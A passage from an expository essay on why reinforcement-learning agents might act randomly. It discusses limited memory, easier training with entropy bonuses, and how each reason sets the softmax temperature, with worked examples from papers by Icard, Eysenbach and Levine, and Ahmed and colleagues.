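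### Too little memory

The 2019 paper by Eysenbach and Levine describes another problem that an entropy bonus solves exactly. A cookie is in one of two jars, and the agent looks in one jar at a time, using the same policy each time, until it finds the cookie. If it looks in the right jar with probability π, it needs 1/π tries on average. The policy that minimizes the expected number of tries chooses each jar with probability proportional to the square root of the probability that the cookie is there.

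If those probabilities are 90% and 10%, the agent should look in the likelier jar 75% of the time, and it needs 1.6 tries on average. Using the probabilities themselves would take 2 tries, and always looking in the likelier jar could take forever. If we write the goal as the logarithm of these probabilities, choosing in proportion to their square roots is a softmax with a temperature of 2, so the task determines the temperature. Randomness helps here only because the agent doesn't remember its last try. If it did, it could check the likelier jar first and then the other, which takes 1.1 tries on average.

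Icard (2019) generalizes this point in *Why Be Random?*. An agent with a probability for every possible state of the world never needs to randomize, because a random mixture of options is no better than the best option in it. Icard gives two exceptions. An agent may run out of time to think while its best available option is a random one, like a penalty taker with a fraction of a second to decide. Or it may have too little memory to carry out a better plan, even with unlimited time to choose its strategy in advance.

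In one example, an agent watches a coin that lands heads either 99% or 90% of the time. It has to keep guessing which, and can remember only its current guess. The best deterministic strategy is to guess 99% until the first tails and 90% from then on. This is right about 68% of the time after 100 flips, but even a 99% coin eventually lands tails, so by 500 flips the agent does little better than chance. The best random strategy also switches to 90% on tails, but after each heads it goes back to 99% with a probability of about 3%. After a few dozen flips, it is right 77% of the time and stays that accurate.

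In another example, a driver will pass 35 stop signs. Each has a 10% chance of a hidden police officer, who will fine the driver 20 for not stopping. Stopping K times costs a total of 1.1 to the power K in wear on the car. A driver who can remember earlier signs does best by stopping 32 times and skipping 3, at an expected cost of 27.1. For a driver who can't, the expected cost is 28.1 for always stopping and 71 for never stopping. Skipping each sign with 10% probability lowers it to 27.4, so randomness recovers most of the benefit of memory.

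Neither example has a temperature. Multiplying every cost by ten would not change the 10% or the 3%. The coin watcher needs randomness at only one point, when it has guessed 90% and sees heads, but a general entropy bonus would add randomness to its other transitions too.

Icard also describes an experiment in which pigeons earned food for pressing two keys in balanced sequences. When they had to balance only single presses or pairs, they learned the best fixed patterns, such as left-left-right-right. When they had to balance triples, the best pattern was eight presses long, and almost all the birds came to press the keys in an order that statistical tests couldn't distinguish from chance. This result fits the memory argument, though the longer pattern is also harder to discover.

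This argument concerns Icard's agent, which has a fixed memory and sees each coin flip once. Icard reports a widespread belief among complexity theorists that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory. That belief does not conflict with the argument, because it concerns computers that can read their input again and whose memory can grow slowly with the size of the problem.

### Easier training

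Randomness can also help the training process find a good policy. Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, tested this on a 5×5 grid, where moving right led to a small reward in one corner and moving down led to a larger one in another. They calculated the exact direction of improvement at every step, so there was no sampling noise. Even so, about 25% of starting points led to the corner with the smaller reward. With an entropy bonus that shrank during training, none of them did.

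A policy that has settled on the worse corner is hard to improve with small changes. If it moves down with a probability of 1% at each step, the chance of four moves down in a row is 1 in 100 million, so making each move slightly more likely barely affects expected reward. If the probability at each step is 25%, the chance is 1 in 256. Ahmed and colleagues found that no small change they sampled improved the settled policy's reward, but after they added entropy to the objective, many small changes improved it.

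They also varied the randomness of policies for simulated robots. For a hopping robot and a walking one, more random policies could be trained with larger steps and ended with 2 to 8 times the reward of the least random ones. For a simulated cheetah, randomness hardly affected the final reward. These experiments provide little evidence about entropy in future values, because each setting had only five training runs and the researchers changed the policy's randomness directly instead of adding a bonus.

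Here α depends on the task, the starting point and the training algorithm. The bonus should be gone by the end of training, and Ahmed and colleagues evaluated their robots with the randomness switched off. Eysenbach and Levine object that solving a smoother problem needn't solve the original one. Shrinking the bonus to zero answers this objection, because the last stage of training uses the original objective.

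### One formula, several temperatures

The table compares what each reason implies. The third column assumes that the real stakes grow, not just the units.

| Reason for randomness | What determines α | If the stakes grow tenfold | When the randomness should end | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile changes | How far an opponent can move the rewards | α grows tenfold if the opponent's reach does | When nobody can respond to the policy | Why the changes would take the form −α log q |
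| Unknown rewards | How uncertain the agent is | α grows tenfold if the uncertainty does | When the agent has learned enough | Why it should explore at random |
| Costly precision | The price of processing | α stays the same, so choices become more precise | When precision is free | Why the cost would be proportional to nats |
| Limited memory | Usually no α; the task sets the probabilities | The probabilities stay the same | When the agent can remember enough | Why a softmax would be the right kind of randomness |
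| Easier training | The task and the training algorithm | α grows tenfold | By the end of training | Why a finished agent should act randomly |

Every reason except the memory argument can produce the same softmax for a single choice, so we can't identify the reason from one set of choices. But the reasons imply different values of α once circumstances change. Suppose an agent has finished training at α = 1 and now knows all the rewards. If the bonus was there for learning or exploration, α should now be zero. If it reflects the resources needed to process information precisely, α should stay at 1 until processing takes fewer resources. If it protects against an opponent, the randomness should stay on after training, when the agent needs that protection.

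A designer could have several of these reasons at once and add up their coefficients, say 0.3 for protection and 0.2 for limited processing. That works for a single choice, but each part would have to change under different conditions, and you can't tell from a single temperature which part should fall when the agent learns something or gets a faster processor.

The reasons also differ in whether they justify counting future entropy as reward. In the earlier two-room example, an agent at α = 1 gave up a reward of 1 for a choice between two actions worth 0.5 each. If entropy is a training aid, this trade isn't justified, since the bonus only needs to keep the policy random. A penalty on precision doesn't justify it either, because adding a second identical action doesn't lower the penalty. Uncertainty about rewards can make a second action valuable, but only while that action's reward is unknown.

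In the game against an opponent, the two-action room is worth 1.193, but only in the game's original form, where the opponent can never lower a reward and must add at least α ln 2 to the reward for one of the two actions. If we subtract α log n in each room, so that the opponent can leave the rewards unchanged, the room is worth 0.5 again. When the rewards are known, none of these reasons by itself justifies giving up reward for a second action that duplicates the first.
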